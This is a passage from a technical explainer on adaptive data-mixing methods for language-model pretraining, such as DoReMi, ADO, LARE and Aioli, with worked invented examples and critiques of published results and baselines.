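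They explain the threshold by competition for limited capacity. Suppose a model can store $M$ bits, the biographies have a share $r$ of training, and each fact makes up a fraction $p$ of the biography text. One more bit spent on facts lowers the average loss by $rp$. If the best possible loss on web text is $C + A M^{-a}$, one more bit spent there lowers the average by $(1-r)\,aA\,M^{-a-1}$. An ideal learner spends nothing on the facts until

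$$\frac{r}{1-r}\; p > aA\,M^{-a-1}$$

For small shares, the threshold is then roughly proportional to $1/(p\,M^{a+1})$, so larger models can learn from smaller shares, and doubling capacity should more than halve the threshold. In a separate test, the minimum frequency at which models learned a fact scaled as model size to the power −1.15, while the theory predicted −1.28.

The theory describes a learner that always uses its capacity optimally, which real training only approximates. The biographies were also unusually uniform. Gu and colleagues expect a varied source such as Wikipedia to show no single jump, because its facts differ in frequency and difficulty and would cross their thresholds at different points. The problem would remain for individual facts.

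### How a slope rule starves such a source

We now add a collection of biographies to the invented example as a fourth source, and all four sources start at 25% of the training data. The model has learned the biographies' phrasing and the most common birthplaces, but not who was born where. Their loss has flattened, and the product of the fitted speed and the reducible loss is 0.005. A slope rule gives the biographies 1.8% of the training data, and ADO's credit loop lowers their share to the 1% minimum.

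In the experiment with 70-million-parameter models, a 25% share was just below the threshold. Raising the share to 40% would have taught the model two-fifths of the facts. The controller lowers the share instead, and the loss then stays flat, which seems to confirm the decision.

A lower share also makes an ordinary plateau much longer. If the model needed another 4,000 steps with the source at 25%, it would need 100,000 steps at 1% to see the same number of examples, and ADO's runs lasted 60,000. Even if the loss started to fall at step 50,000 and the controller's preference for the source jumped from 1% to 20%, the averaging would keep the actual share to about 3% after another 1,000 steps and 6% at the end of the run.

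Other signals can fail on this source too. Raw loss would keep the biographies in the mixture, but it would also keep the log files. Excess loss could distinguish them if the reference model had learned the facts in the biographies. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in model size, so a small reference model may not have learned them. Its loss on the biographies would then be as high as the training model's, and the excess would be close to zero.

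Developers can make such a source learnable without giving it a larger share. In one experiment, a model trained on 1.28 million biographies recalled almost none of them. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies, each remaining one appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose to 37%. Keeping 56% of them gave 40% accuracy, but keeping 62.5% gave nearly zero. For biographies from Wikipedia, they instead added very short versions of the key facts while keeping the overall share fixed. When the short versions amounted to 30% of the original text, the model learned about 20 times as many facts.

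When the loss on a source is flat, the model may have learned all it can from that source, or it may not have started learning from it yet. To find out which, a developer can train a copy of the model with a much larger share of that source for a while. If the loss falls, the old share was too small. If it stays flat, the model may have nothing left to learn from the source, or the trial may have been too short to get past the plateau.

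## Turning the signal into sampling weights or loss coefficients

Two controllers can use the same signal and still train very different models, because they can differ in how fast they change the source weights and in whether they sample more text from a favoured source or give its loss a larger coefficient.

### The settings

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size: how far one reading moves the weights | The run ends before the weights have adapted | The weights follow noise |
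| Smoothing: how many past readings the controller averages | Single batches move the weights | The average describes an earlier model |
| Minimum weight | A source can drop out and hardly return | The minimums use up the mixture, and small sources repeat |
| Warm-up: steps before the controller starts | It acts on losses that don't yet distinguish the sources | Much of the run is over before it starts |
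| Update interval | It corrects again before the last correction has had an effect | The weights are out of date |

Many controllers, including DoReMi, multiply each source's weight by $e^{\eta s}$ at every update, where $s$ is the source's signal and $\eta$ is the step size. If one source's signal stays 0.10 nats above another's, the ratio of their weights doubles in about 7 updates at a step size of 1, and in almost 700 at 0.01.

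Noise accumulates too, but more slowly. With the standard error of 0.23 nats calculated earlier for a source that supplies 1% of a batch, $n$ independent readings move the logarithm of its weight by $0.10\,\eta n$ because of the signal and typically by $0.23\,\eta\sqrt{n}$ because of noise. The step size cancels from the ratio of the two, so the signal always needs about 21 updates to become twice as large as the noise. By then, noise alone has typically changed the weight by a factor of 2.9 at a step size of 1, but by only 11% at 0.1. A small step size limits how far the weights move while the readings are still mostly noise, but it doesn't make the readings more accurate.

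The update interval has to suit how quickly the smoothed signal responds. If the signal takes 100 steps to reflect a change in the mixture, a controller that updates at every step applies the same correction 100 times. With a signal of 0.10 and a step size of 1, those 100 updates multiply the source's weight by about 22,000 relative to a source whose signal is zero, whereas a single update multiplies it by 1.1. Xia and colleagues' controller largely avoids this problem by updating every 400 steps.

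A minimum weight matters most under multiplicative rules. If a source's signal is 0.10 nats above the rest, raising its weight from 0.001% to 10% takes 93 updates, but raising it from a 1% minimum takes only 24. With 22 sources, however, a 1% minimum for each fixes 22% of the mixture in advance.

### Feedback from raw loss

A controller that gives more weight to sources with higher loss partly corrects itself, because training on a source lowers its loss and therefore its weight. In the following simulation, each of two sources gets a share proportional to *e* raised to its loss. Each round removes a fraction of each source's reducible loss equal to half that source's share, and training on one source doesn't lower the other's loss.

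One pair is new and old web pages. Both have a floor of 2.30 nats, but the new pages start at a loss of 3.80 and the old pages at 2.80. The other pair is the log files and web text from the invented example.

| Round | New web pages (the old ones get the rest) | Log files (web text gets the rest) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 90% |
| 2 | 63% | 90% |
| 3 | 57% | 90% |
| 4 | 55% | 90% |

The new pages lose their advantage as the model learns them. The loss on the log files can drop by at most 0.05 nats, so their share rises slightly instead, to 93% once the loss on web text has reached its floor. The self-correction acts only on the reducible part of the loss, so it fails on the log files, which need it most.

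### Feedback from falling loss

A rule that gives more weight to sources whose loss falls more has the opposite weakness. Sampling a source more often makes its loss fall more, so the rule samples it more often next time.

The next simulation starts with equal shares for the three invented sources, then sets each share in proportion to how much that source's loss fell in the previous round. In each round, a source's reducible loss shrinks by its share times its speed. The speed is 0.4 for code and 0.2 for the others. The last two columns show how many nats the loss would fall in a round that used only that source.

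| Round | Web text | Code | Log files | Possible fall, web text | Possible fall, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 37% | 59% | 4% | 0.093 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 0.3% | 0.086 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 26% | 74% | 0.03% | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 27% | 73% | under 0.01% | 0.077 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | under 0.01% | 0.073 | 0.038 |

From round 4 on, a token of web text would lower the loss more than a token of code, but code still gets most of the training data for three more rounds because its earlier share of the data produced its later progress. The log files have dropped out of the training data, which happens to be right, but the biographies from the previous section would have dropped out in the same way.

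The strength of this effect depends on how the new share is calculated from the old one. Here the new share is proportional to the old share, so an advantage persists until the reducible loss shrinks. ADO's sampling credit uses only the square root of the old share, which lets the weights settle. If a rule multiplied the old share by the measured fall in loss, a 55:45 split between two identical sources would become 60:40, then 69:31, then 83:17, even if their reducible losses stayed the same.

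Dividing the fall in loss by the source's share removes the effect. With the same starting values, code would peak at 59% and drop below web text by round 6. The division also amplifies noise, since dividing by a share of 4% multiplies the reading's error by 25. Online Data Mixing has a related problem when it divides losses by sampling weights.

### Oscillating weights and a Bayesian remedy

DoReMi's weights oscillate. To address this, *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* proposes ByDoRe, which trains a trial model and learns a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single set of weights.

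1. Measure the loss on a small batch from each source.
2. Feed these losses to a small neural network, which outputs two numbers per source. They define a gamma distribution, a distribution over positive numbers.
3. Draw a number for each source from its gamma distribution. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, from which the method draws sampling weights that add up to one.
4. Build a batch with those weights and update the trial model.
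5. Adjust the network so that its average mixture would have lowered the loss on a validation set, with a penalty for moving far from a uniform distribution over mixtures.

The final mixture is the average one under the learned distribution. The weights moved much more smoothly than DoReMi's and settled sooner.

When the Bayesian part was removed and the weights were adjusted directly, the weights oscillated violently and ended up almost entirely on the web crawl Pile-CC. The full method gave Pile-CC 59% and Wikipedia 31%. But the validation text came from Pile-CC, so minimising validation loss should produce roughly that nearly pure Pile-CC mixture. The Bayesian part may have helped mainly by keeping the method from fully minimising that loss. The ablation can't separate the effect of this pull towards other sources from the effect of smoothing, and the paper didn't test a plain moving average.

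The searches used a trial model with 1 million parameters and 0.4 billion tokens. Models with 1 billion parameters were then trained on 150 billion tokens of the resulting mixtures. Their average scores over 13 tests were 48.5% with ByDoRe's mixture and 47.9% with DoReMi's. With only GitHub and the Enron emails as sources, the averages were 38.4% and 38.2%. The stronger argument for ByDoRe is that its search took 87 times less compute than DoReMi's in the main comparison. DoReMi probably lost little accuracy to the oscillation because it averages its weights over the whole trial run. Averaging doesn't protect a main run whose weights are adjusted during training, because the model trains on every change in the weights.

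### More text or stronger errors

A controller can double a source's influence by doubling either its sampling weight or its loss coefficient. In plain gradient descent, the source contributes the same amount to the average update either way, but doubling the coefficient produces more noise. If code makes up 10% of the batch, doubling its coefficient also doubles the random error in its gradient. Doubling its share to 20% instead averages that error over twice as many examples, so the variance is half what it would be with the doubled coefficient.

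A loss coefficient can increase a source's influence without drawing more text from it. This helps when a source is so small that its text would start to repeat at a higher sampling weight.

Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, argue that sampling weights and loss coefficients should follow different quantities. In linear regression, where all sources share the same true relationship but differ in noise, the best loss coefficient is inversely proportional to a source's noise variance. The best number of samples is proportional to the source's coefficient, its importance to the developer and the spread of its gradients. A source can therefore need more samples but a smaller coefficient than another. In one experiment, the noise variances were 1 and 20, and the noisier source had larger inputs, which spread its gradients more widely.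 The method sampled that source more often but gave its errors less weight.

Salmani and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with a fifth of the labels in one of two groups randomly changed. Adjusting the loss coefficients improved the network, but adjusting the sampling did not help. The images in the two groups were alike, so their gradients had a similar spread. The network had 100 hidden units and was the largest they tested. They note that their rule for general models assumes independent examples, whereas the tokens of a text depend on one another.

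In language modelling, the evidence on whether sampling weights or loss coefficients work better seems contradictory. In the ByDoRe experiments, weighted sampling within each batch gave a much lower validation loss than uniform sampling with the same weights used as loss coefficients. Yet the next controller improves results with coefficients alone. The size of the coefficients may explain the difference. If Pile-CC supplies one seventeenth of the text, it needs a coefficient of 10 to match a 59% share, which makes its gradient variance ten times what sampling would give. Coefficients near 1 or 2 add far less noise. The extra variance may also have hurt DoReMi's larger trial models.

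### LARE: turning high-loss sources down

Li and colleagues keep the mixture fixed and let LARE set the coefficients. It keeps a moving average $\hat L_i$ of each source's loss, with 1% of each new reading, and an average $\hat\pi_i$ of the source's share of the tokens that count towards the loss. The coefficient for the next step is

$$w_i = \frac{\hat L_i^{-1/2}}{\sum_j \hat\pi_j\, \hat L_j^{-1/2}}$$

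The denominator keeps the average coefficient at one, so the controller changes the balance between sources without scaling the whole loss. If the sources in the invented example have equal shares, the coefficients are 0.92 for web text, 1.40 for code and 0.69 for the log files, so the log files, with their random identifiers, get the least weight.

The averaging is as precise as a plain mean of 199 readings and lags by only about 100 steps. In runs where mathematics supplied 8 of the 128 sequences in a batch, a spread of 0.5 nats between sequences would give the average a standard error of about 0.013 nats. Taking the square root halves the relative error passed on to the coefficient, so noise should hardly move the weights.

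**The argument from gradient noise.** Li and colleagues consider points scattered in many dimensions, each labeled by the side of a plane on which it lies, with a small fraction $\rho$ of the labels flipped at random. They prove that the lowest achievable loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt\rho$ and that, at this minimum, the variance of the gradient is proportional to the loss in every direction except one. Flipping four times as many labels therefore doubles both the loss and the gradient's variance in those directions, which raises the gradient's typical size by a factor of 1.41. Dividing the source's coefficient by 1.41 restores the original noise level, so the coefficient should scale with the loss raised to the power −1/2.

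The proof applies only as the fraction of flipped labels approaches zero, and it covers binary classification rather than a choice among 50,000 tokens. Using it to compare sources also requires that they have similar dimensions and constants. Li and colleagues present the proof as motivation for the exponent, not as a law of language models.

The proof also uses the lowest achievable loss, which for a strong model is close to the entropy floor, but LARE has to substitute the current loss. This matters little in the example, where the true floors would give 0.89, 1.51 and 0.61. The choice of exponent is less well supported. With squared errors, the lowest loss equals the noise variance, so the regression result of Salmani and colleagues corresponds to an exponent of −1, which would give 0.77, 1.80 and 0.43. Li and colleagues tested only their own exponent.

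LARE also has a mild reinforcing feedback, because a source's coefficient rises as its loss falls. While the text is fresh, the floor on each source's loss limits this effect. Code starts with 1.53 times the coefficient of web text and can reach only 1.70 times once both are at their floors. But if a source is repeated, the model can memorise it and push its training loss below the floor. At a training loss of 0.01, that source would count almost 17 times as much as web text. The experiments didn't test this, because every source had enough text to avoid repetition. The mathematics collection held 17.2 billion tokens, and the longest runs used 15 billion of them.

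**Results at 30 billion tokens.** The main model had about 1.6 billion parameters and trained on web text and worked mathematics problems in a ratio of 7 to 1. The coefficients stayed at one for the first 20,000 of 57,220 steps. The runs below used the optimiser Muon, which turns gradients into parameter updates. GSM8K is a test of school-level word problems.

| Web text : mathematics | Coefficient of mathematics relative to web text | MMLU | GSM8K |
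|---|---|---|---|
| 7:1 | 1 | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| 7:1 | 2, fixed | 32.27 | 38.59 |
| 7:1 | LARE, about 2.3 | 32.24 | 39.80 |
| 7:1 | 4, fixed | 32.07 | 43.29 |
| 7:1 | 7, fixed | 31.19 | 48.98 |
| 3:1 | 1 | 32.16 | 43.67 |

LARE found a reasonable coefficient in one run, without a search, but the results don't show that it was the best one. With a fixed coefficient of 4, the model scored 3.5 points higher on GSM8K and only 0.17 points lower on MMLU, which is less than MMLU's sampling error of 0.4.

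In the last row, doubling the amount of mathematics, from a 7:1 mixture to 3:1, without any controller produced nearly the same MMLU score as LARE and a higher GSM8K score. The 3:1 mixture also beat LARE at 7:1 on GSM8K with the two other optimisers the team tried. However, LARE achieved most of this gain with half as much mathematics text, which matters when such text is scarce. Adding LARE to the 3:1 mixture raised GSM8K from 43.67 to 55.19 and lowered MMLU by 0.11.

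The drawback was clearer at 1:1, where MMLU fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points with all three optimisers. Mathematics made up about 43% of the tokens that counted towards the loss in this mixture, and LARE raised its influence to 68% with one of the optimisers. GSM8K rose by 5 to 12 points in all nine combinations of optimiser and mixture. Each configuration was generally run only once, so the results don't show how much scores vary between repeated runs. The GSM8K gain is still credible because it appeared in all nine comparisons, but the evidence for the small changes in MMLU is weaker.

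The team then did longer runs with its own optimiser, training on 240 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code in a ratio of 7:0.5:0.5.

| Test | Equal coefficients | LARE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.13 | 34.96 |
| GSM8K | 29.72 | 46.78 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 15.80 | 24.80 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.68 | 24.39 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 9.80 | 15.40 |

The average gain was 7.84 points, compared with 5.90 after 120 billion tokens. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its gain of 6.71 points amounts to 11 more solved problems. The mathematics gain is much too large to be explained by such sampling error. The model trained with equal coefficients scored lower on GSM8K even after 240 billion tokens than LARE did after 120 billion (41.55).

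In smaller models, LARE's effect on held-out loss looks more like a trade-off than a general improvement. In models with 124 to 774 million parameters, it lowered the loss on mathematics by 6% to 7% but raised the loss on web text by 0.3% to 0.5%. At the smallest size, the GSM8K score fell from 2.73 to 1.67, though both scores are close to zero.

### Why opposite rules can both report gains

LARE gives less weight to high-loss sources, while a method by Daouda Sow and colleagues gives more weight to high-loss samples. According to *DataFlex*, the latter also improved convergence and overall performance. These results don't have to conflict, because LARE compares sources and Sow's method compares samples. Loss floors differ less within a source than between sources, so a high loss compared with other samples from the same source is better evidence that the model has something left to learn.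 A training system could sensibly give more weight to the higher-loss samples within each source while giving less weight to high-loss sources.

*ToReMi* (2025) notes that researchers use high loss to identify both challenging and noisy text, even for single samples. The balance between the two can change during a run. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) scores each sample by how much training on it would change the model's loss on that same sample. It gives high-scoring samples more weight early in the run, when they tend to be new material, and less weight later, when they are mostly noise and outliers.

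Whether to raise or lower the weights of high-loss sources also depends on the current weights. Salmani and colleagues' general rule compares the weighted loss with the loss the developer wants to lower. If the weighted loss is too low, the rule tends to raise the weights of high-loss sources, and if it is too high, the rule tends to lower them, with a separate penalty for sources whose losses vary widely. They suggest this may explain why removing high-loss examples improves some models and harms others.

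The choice of tests also matters, because LARE's low-loss sources were mathematics and code, and so were the subjects of four of the five tests in the longest runs. A rule that raised the coefficients of those sources for any other reason might have done as well. If the low-loss source had been boilerplate such as licence notices, with a loss of 0.10, LARE would have given it 3.5 times the coefficient of code. The 7:1 mixture also left plenty of room for more mathematics, whereas at 1:1 the same rule began to harm general knowledge. None of the fixed coefficients the team tried reduced the influence of mathematics, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of following the loss from the benefit of giving mathematics more influence.

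## Testing the controller against a fixed mixture

Comparing a controller with good fixed mixtures can show whether adjusting the mixture based on the losses helped, but several published tests include only one of the obvious baselines.

### What a fair test needs

Developers should compare a controller with three fixed mixtures: natural, uniform and tuned. The natural mixture beat the uniform one in the larger ADO runs, but the uniform mixture is hard to beat when the final score counts every source equally. Developers find the tuned mixture by training on several candidate mixtures, so comparing the controller with it shows whether the controller does better than an ordinary search.

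A further run with the mixture fixed at the controller's average shares can separate the effect of each source's total share from the effect of when the model trained on it. If the resulting model is just as good, the controller found a good mixture, but changing it during training added nothing.

All models in the comparison need the same number of training tokens, and the comparison has to include the compute for any extra models. If a method trains two additional models as large as the main one, a fair baseline could train for three times as long. The compute for runs used to tune the controller's settings counts too.

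Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. Suppose a controller improves perplexity by 0.27, and perplexity varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one run per method, the standard error of the difference is 0.42, so the improvement could easily be luck. With ten runs per method, it falls to 0.13.

The final score should come from text that the controller is never given. A controller that uses held-out losses partly fits its decisions to the noise in them, so the test requires a second held-out set.

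How results are averaged over sources can also determine whether the controller or the fixed mixture scores better. Many papers average perplexities, which gives high-loss sources more influence. In the invented example, removing the last 0.05 nats of reducible loss from the log files lowers their perplexity by 7.2 points, from 148.4 to 141.2, while removing all 0.50 nats from web text lowers its perplexity by only 6.5 points. Averaging losses instead avoids this distortion.

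### How one source affects the loss on another

DoReMi, ADO and Online Data Mixing judge each source mainly by its own loss. But training on code may also improve predictions on web text. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, describe such effects with a matrix. They divide training into rounds and model the loss on source $i$ after round $t$ as

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^t - \sum_j A_{ij}^t\, p_j^t,$$

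where $p_j^t$ is the share of source $j$ in that round. The entry $A_{ij}^t$ is the fall in the loss on source $i$ per unit of share given to source $j$. The diagonal entries describe how each source's data affects its own loss, and the others describe cross-source effects.

The following invented matrix covers web text, with a loss of 2.80 nats, and code, with a loss of 1.20.

| | Training on web text | Training on code |
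|---|---|---|
| Fall in the loss on web text | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Fall in the loss on code | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| Total fall | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Web text has a higher loss than code and a larger reducible loss, and training on web text lowers the web text loss faster than training on code lowers the code loss. A controller that used any of these signals alone would favour web text. But training on code lowers the sum of the two losses more, because it also lowers the loss on web text. A round with 80% web text lowers the sum by 0.068 nats, and a round with 80% code lowers it by 0.077. If the developer cared only about web text, web text would be the better choice.

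Chen and colleagues found such reversals in real training. They trained a model for 2,000 steps on 60% GitHub code and 40% web text from C4, then estimated the matrix by trying different mixtures for another 100 steps. Training on C4 lowered the loss on both sources, by 0.104 on C4 and 0.027 on GitHub. Training on GitHub lowered the loss on GitHub by 0.119 but raised the loss on C4 by 0.010. Training on C4 thus reduced the total loss more, by 0.131 compared with 0.109. When the team fitted a matrix without cross-source effects to the same runs, GitHub ranked above C4.

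The best source can also change during a run. With equal shares, GitHub had the larger total at step 2,000 and C4 did at step 4,000, but C4's lead was only 0.001, too small to justify changing the mixture.

### The matrices that other methods imply

Once a controller has a matrix, it can raise the share of sources with large column totals:

$$p_j^{t+1} \propto p_j^t\, \exp\Big(\eta \sum_i A_{ij}^t\Big)$$

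DoReMi, Skill-It (2023) and DoGE (2023) all have updates of the same form, so Chen and colleagues could work out the matrix that each method implicitly assumes.

| Method | Entry for the effect of source $j$ on source $i$ | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Clipped excess loss if $i = j$, otherwise zero | 2 |
| Skill-It | Current loss on $i$, times the relative fall in that loss when a separate model trains only on $j$ | One per source |
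| DoGE | Dot product of the gradients of $i$ and $j$ | 1 |
| Aioli | Measured during the run | 0 |

DoReMi's matrix leaves out how training on one source affects loss on another. Its diagonal entries measure the model's current distance from a reference model, which doesn't necessarily show how quickly more training would close that gap.

Skill-It includes cross-source effects but measures the relative falls in loss only once, over whole training runs. These falls include everything a model learns from scratch, even what the model in the main run already knows. Suppose the invented losses are also the final losses of models trained on one source each, all starting from 10.8 nats. The loss on log files then falls by 54%, so their diagonal entry is 5.00 × 0.54 = 2.7. The entries for web text and code are 2.1 and 1.1. Log files get the largest entry even though the model has almost nothing left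 to learn from them. Cross-source effects may offset this, since a model trained only on log files learns little about ordinary text.

DoGE directly estimates how training on one source currently affects the loss on another. A small update on source $j$ lowers the loss on source $i$ by about the step size times the dot product of the two sources' gradients. The update therefore helps both sources when the dot product is positive but harms source $i$ when it is negative. However, gradients from single batches are noisy, and computing them separately for each source takes more computation than recording losses.

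Chen and colleagues point out that their framework reproduces what these methods do, but not what their designers wanted. DoReMi, for example, is designed to reduce the worst excess loss, so a test that scores the average over sources measures performance on a different goal.

### How Aioli measures its matrix

Aioli makes small, deliberate changes to the mixture during the main run and records the effect on each source's loss. In the experiments with two sources, a run of 5,000 steps consisted of 20 rounds of 250 steps.

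1. Train for 32 steps on two test mixtures, one with shares of 62.5% and 37.5% and the other with the shares reversed. Alternate between them in short blocks of four steps, in random order, so that neither gets all the early or late steps.
2. Measure the held-out loss on both sources after each block, and average the falls for each test mixture.
3. Solve a system of linear equations for the entries of the matrix.
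4. Rescale the matrix and update the shares. Without rescaling, the first updates would be much larger than later ones, because losses fall more slowly as training goes on.
5. Train on the new mixture for the remaining 218 steps.

With the invented matrix, the loss on web text would fall by 0.04875 nats per round under the test mixture with more web text and by 0.04125 under the other. These rates add up to 0.090, the sum of the two entries for web text. They differ by 0.0075, and dividing this by 0.25, the difference in shares, gives 0.030, the difference between the entries. The entries are therefore 0.060 and 0.030.

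That division also multiplies any error in the measured difference by four. Using only one source in each block would avoid this, but batches from a single source can disturb training. Aioli instead mixes sources within each block, which makes the batches more varied but the estimates noisier.

### Results on six combinations of sources

Chen and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on two, three or all seven sources of SlimPajama. They averaged the results over five seeds, or three for the full dataset. The controller used one half of the held-out text, and the test scores came from the other half. The table gives the average test perplexity of the uniform mixture and each method's difference from it, so negative numbers are improvements. Grid search could use ten full runs to choose a fixed mixture, and so could data mixing laws, which fit a formula to trial runs.

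| Sources | Uniform | Grid search | Mixing laws | Skill-It | DoReMi | DoGE | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.53 | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.31 | +0.42 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 | 35.99 | −0.41 | −0.11 | +0.55 | +5.30 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.19 | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.73 | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.44 |
| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | 35.11 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.39 | +1.84 | −0.23 |
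| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.58 | +0.30 | +0.24 | −0.20 | +6.90 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| All seven | 26.43 | +0.49 | +1.64 | −0.18 | +0.70 | +0.95 | −0.24 |

Aioli beat the uniform mixture on all six combinations, which none of the earlier methods did. However, it lowered perplexity by only 0.27 points on average, which is 0.8%, or less than 0.01 nats of loss. Skill-It's average gain was almost as large, at 0.24 points. Aioli had the best score on only two combinations, and on one of them it beat Skill-It by just 0.001 points. Its main advantages are that it never did worse than the baseline and needs no separate training runs.

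DoReMi's two large failures came from giving GitHub most of the training mixture, 86% in the pair with C4 and 71% in the combination with CommonCrawl and Wikipedia. On the Pile, DoReMi had cut GitHub's share, so the same rule can raise or lower a source's share depending on the set-up. Averaging perplexities probably makes the failures look worse, since code usually has a lower perplexity than web text.

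The linear formula fits the losses well, but the methods often use inaccurate matrix entries in it. When the team fitted the entries to actual runs, the formula explained 95% of the variation in losses across the six combinations, and a static version for whole runs explained 99%. The team then compared the column totals of each method's own matrix with those of the fitted one. Methods with more accurate totals tended to beat uniform sampling by more, and accuracy accounted for about half the variation in their results.

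The formula fit less well in other settings. It explained 82% of the variation when training continued from a model about halfway through pretraining, and only 42% in fine-tuning on nine tasks. With books and C4 as the sources, adding more books eventually raised the loss on books, which a linear formula cannot represent.

**Accounting for cross-source effects added little.** A version of Aioli that ignored them improved perplexity by 0.23 points on average, compared with 0.27 for the full version, and did better than the full version on two of the six combinations. A version that measured the matrix only once and then kept the mixture fixed improved perplexity by 0.14 points on average. In the largest experiment, which used all seven sources, this fixed version improved perplexity by 0.33 points, compared with 0.24 for the full version, so adapting the mixture throughout the run was unnecessary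 there.

**Choosing the mixture one round at a time can miss the best schedule.** Most controllers choose the mixture that seems best for the next stretch of training. One experiment tested this approach by splitting training into two halves and trying all 81 schedules that used one of nine mixtures in each half. For GitHub and C4, choosing the best mixture for each half in turn gave 60% GitHub and then 40%, with a perplexity of 36.5. The best schedule had 30% GitHub and then 60%, with a perplexity of 34.7. That difference is more than five times Aioli's gain on the same pair, although it comes from a single seed. On the other two pairs tested, choosing step by step gave the best schedule, which for arXiv and Stack Exchange was a constant mixture.

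The runs with two or three sources used only about 82 million tokens, or half a token per parameter, so they mostly cover early training. Aioli also beat the uniform mixture in models with 1.4 billion parameters, by 0.28 and 0.40 points on two combinations.

The claim that Aioli needs no extra runs leaves out some of the computation involved. With two sources, the controller measures held-out losses after each of 160 blocks in a run. Its settings were also chosen separately for different combinations of sources. On arXiv and Stack Exchange, the gain ranged from 0.003 to 0.283 points across the settings tested, so a developer who didn't know the right settings would need trial runs to find them.

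The baseline also matters. The team did not test the natural mixture, and the uniform mixture is a much weaker baseline when the target text comes from outside the training sources. In one such test, models trained on arXiv, books and GitHub had to predict Stack Exchange text. Aioli improved on the uniform mixture by 4.0 points, but grid search improved on it by 7.2 and DoGE by 7.6, so beating the uniform mixture did not show that a mixture was well chosen.

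### Predicting a mixture from trial runs

*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) divides the methods that predict a mixture from small trial runs into three groups. The first group fits a formula for the loss, the second learns weights from a training signal in a trial model, as DoReMi does, and the third trains a general regression model.

Data mixing laws, published by Jiasheng Ye and colleagues in 2024, belong to the first group. They describe the final loss on each source as

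$$L_i(p) = c_i + b_i \exp\Big(-\sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j\Big),$$

where $c_i$, $b_i$ and the matrix $A$ come from a fit to several trial runs. Developers then choose the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss. The formula includes cross-source effects, but fitting it takes at least one more run than there are sources.

Short trial runs can give very poor predictions. When Chen and colleagues allowed ten trial runs of 2,000 steps for a main run of 40,000 steps on all seven sources, the predicted mixture led to a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for the uniform mixture. Switching to Aioli after the first 2,000 steps lowered perplexity to 25.7. Most of that 12-point improvement probably came from abandoning a bad mixture, since Aioli starts again from uniform shares and uniform sampling alone was 11.3 points better than the predicted mixture.

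RegMix, a 2024 method by Qian Liu and colleagues, trains 512 small models on different mixtures of 17 sources. It then uses regression with decision trees to predict the final loss from each source's share of the mixture. This doesn't require a particular formula relating the shares to the loss, but it takes many trial runs.

*RegMix-D* makes fuller use of those runs by recording losses during training. Its regression model predicts the loss at the next recorded step from the training step, the mixture and the current loss. To plan a schedule in advance, the method chooses the best mixture for one stage and feeds the predicted loss into the next prediction. Errors can accumulate this way, so a second mode uses the main model's actual losses instead. In the experiments, the first stage used the Pile's own weights, and the mixture then changed at five points in the run.

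The main model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens of the Pile.

| Method | Average score on 13 tasks |
|---|---|
| The Pile's own weights | 44.80 |
| DoReMi | 47.10 |
| RegMix | 47.41 |
| RegMix-D, planned in advance | 48.09 |
| RegMix-D, using losses from the main run | 48.44 |

Planning a changing mixture raised the score by 0.68 points over RegMix, and using the main run's losses added another 0.35. With only 128 trial models, the gains were 0.52 and 0.22. Most of the improvement over RegMix therefore came from the planned changes, which don't use losses from the main run.

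Another result suggests that the measured losses had little influence. The method multiplies the main model's loss by a correction factor before using it, because the main model has a lower loss than the trial models, which are a thousand times smaller. Across the tested settings, this factor ranged from 1.07 to 2.00, but the average score varied by less than 0.25 points. The team interprets this as robustness, but it may mean that the controller hardly depends on the measured loss.

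*RegMix-D* also uses only one loss, measured on text from the web crawl Pile-CC, so it isn't designed to balance the losses of different sources. The comparison includes neither the uniform nor the natural mixture.

### Online Data Mixing and DoReMi in DataFlex

*DataFlex* tested Online Data Mixing alongside its replication of DoReMi and repeated the shorter comparison with a second model. The table gives the overall loss on SlimPajama in nats per token.

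| Model and training tokens | Natural | DoReMi | Online Data Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 6 billion | 4.217 | 4.134 | 4.244 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 6 billion | 3.409 | 3.358 | 3.471 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 30 billion | 3.584 | 3.562 | 3.429 |

The paper's abstract reports that both methods improve perplexity at both token budgets. The table contradicts this for Online Data Mixing, which did worse than the natural mixture in both of the shorter comparisons. In the longer run, it had the lowest loss on six of the seven sources. Loss fell most on arXiv, from 4.54 to 3.49, and on GitHub, from 3.16 to 2.26.

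Both sources have small shares in the natural mixture, so any method that samples them more often might produce similar gains. The team did not compare the controller with a uniform or tuned fixed mixture, which would show whether using the losses helped. Its version of Online Data Mixing also differs from the published one and tends to favour rare sources more strongly. The results therefore show that the natural mixture can be improved, but not that improving it requires a controller.

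### The fixed mixture behind Olmo 3

Sheared LLaMA showed in 2023 that developers can use a loss-driven controller to train a model they release. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, instead used *Olmix* to choose fixed mixtures for pretraining. Mayee Chen, who led the work on Aioli, is also the first author of *Olmix*. We can't tell from this one recipe how common either approach is, but it is a detailed record of why a team may choose its mixture in advance.

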